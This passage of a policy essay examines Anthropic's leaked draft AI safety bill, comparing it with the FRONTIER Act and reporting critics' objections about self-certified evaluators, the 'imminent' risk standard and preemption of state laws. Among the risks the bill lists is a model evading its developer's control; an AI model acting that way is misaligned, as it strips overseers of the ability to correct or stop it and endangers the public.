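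Hashim thinks a law with tough safety standards and mandatory approval of the most powerful models could pass within months, partly because legislators now have less to fear from the industry's super PACs. If legislators see the result that way, the losses could change policy even if AI swayed hardly any votes. President Trump could still veto the law, and the Democrats don't have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him.

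### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic publicly called for governments to have the power to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and to fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous, Quartz (2026) reported.

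The bill that Politico published on 16 October was Anthropic's attempt to turn these ideas into law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) sets out its terms. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each leading company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on what they found. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

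The department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July.

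| | Anthropic's June proposal | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking a model | Government power to block models with a significant risk of catastrophe | A court order, if the department proves a foreseeable and imminent risk | Government power to stop risky models |
| Outside evaluators | Mandatory testing | Register, but certify themselves | Have to meet official requirements |
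| State laws on the most powerful models | Stay unless the federal law is at least as rigorous | Mostly overridden, including states' power to suspend a model | Mostly overridden |

### Why safety advocates called it weak

The evaluators drew some of the strongest criticism. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, since the draft sets no standards for them. Even without bribery, a company in a race will be tempted to hire a firm that takes six days and asks no hard questions over one that takes six weeks and does. David Karpf had raised much the same worry about Amodei's plan to bring evaluators into the company.

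The word "imminent" could also cause trouble. Suppose evaluators see a one in twenty chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic within two years, and that the epidemic would kill a million people. That is 50,000 deaths on average, but a judge could reasonably decide that the danger is neither certain nor close enough to count as imminent. The department would have to make its own case, and the judge would not have to defer to it or to the evaluators.

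The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry" because it would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

The draft would override state laws such as California's and New York's, but it wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If the rules turned out to be too weak, only Congress could strengthen them, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that AI is advancing extremely fast.

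Hashim did like some of it, including the provisions on companies' security and on AI that does AI research, which he thought better than the FRONTIER Act's. One of the critics he linked to was Bores, whom groups with money from Anthropic had spent millions trying to elect. Bores's criticism counts against the theory that people who want AI regulation are working for Anthropic.

### How Anthropic replied

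Anthropic first defended the draft, with a spokesperson calling its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, made concessions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws, which the company admitted was "not precise enough".

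In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprints much of Cimino's statement and argues with it. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few offices and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, but that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing an AI law that didn't constrain state or federal regulation. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and should probably be revisited.

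Cimino said the power to block models was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever did. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, because over the summer the Trump administration had used export controls to shut down two of its most advanced models after a series of hurried phone calls. Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously, but thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He concluded that Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

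Cimino also said the draft wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's report that the draft bars any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. If Anthropic meant to leave those powers alone, it needs to rewrite that clause too.

### Regulatory capture and the company's support

Anthropic faces accusations of capture whether it supports strict rules or weak ones. When it asked for strict rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse it of trying to lock in its own dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. In October the complaint was that its rules were too weak. A company can have selfish reasons for wanting either, but the same clause can't usually serve both, because rules that lock out rivals are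 expensive to comply with, and Hashim complained that this draft would let companies buy cheap audits.

Other critics distrust the involvement itself, whatever the bill contains. In *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, Gallagher (2026) argues that letting companies that want to shape regulation fund campaigns and safety initiatives is dangerous for Democrats. A legislator who relies on a company's money and expertise may come to see its preferences as common sense. Recent history lends this suspicion some support. The AI Now Institute recalls that AI companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation", but that the main message had become opposition to regulation once Trump returned to office.

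But companies that want no new rules can also use the charge of regulatory capture. According to Gage, Leading the Future's backers believe that regulation entrenches established firms. Yet the network got $25 million from the president of OpenAI, one of the most established AI firms, and his wife. A voter who distrusts AI companies might hear the backers' argument, decide that a safety law is a plot by Anthropic, and end up on the same side as OpenAI's president.

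Distrust of AI companies can therefore increase support for regulation in general while helping to defeat a particular bill. If people reject every bill that an AI company supports, any of these companies could defeat a bill by praising it.

Encode shows a better way to use distrust, since it evidently read both Anthropic's draft and a Massachusetts safety bill rather than looking only at who supported them. Its general counsel was furious about the draft, yet Encode and Anthropic both supported the bill, while OpenAI objected to the bill's wording on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

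### Judging a rule by its terms

A self-serving rule can still be good. A company that wants protection from arbitrary shutdowns is looking after itself, but the public also benefits if officials can't close a business on a whim. Asking what a rule would newly allow or prevent is more useful than asking whether it is self-serving.

The rigor of inspections depends largely on who chooses the inspectors. If the company picks and pays them and nobody licenses them, they have a reason to go easy on it, because they will want its business next year. A regulator could instead charge every large developer a fee and assign the inspectors itself, so that developers couldn't shop around for an easy one. Heidy Khlaaf's proposal would stop companies from choosing their own auditors, but Anthropic's draft would not.

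The companies that create the danger should also bear the costs. Anthropic's June proposal did this well, because it covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. It would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, but not to a start-up with twenty employees. That exemption counts against the claim that the proposal was meant to crush small competitors.

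A federal law that replaces state laws should be at least as strong as they are, and officials should be able to tighten it as the technology changes. The draft fell short of Anthropic's own standard from June, since it would have taken powers away from the states without giving equivalent ones to the Commerce Department. Letting the department update the standards could fix this, as could leaving state laws in force until the department has written some.

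A reader who suspects she is biased against a company could imagine that its fiercest critic had drafted the same text. If she would then support a clause she had opposed, she was judging the company rather than the clause. People who admire Anthropic could try the reverse. If OpenAI had proposed a bill under which evaluators certify themselves and are paid by the companies they inspect, few of these admirers would have called it a safety bill.

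Anthropic's revised bill will be better evidence of its motives than the leaked one. If the company only edits the wording on state laws, its critics will have good reason to think it wanted weak rules. Accepting licensed evaluators and a faster way to stop a dangerous model would instead mean agreeing to terms that could cost it a lot of money.
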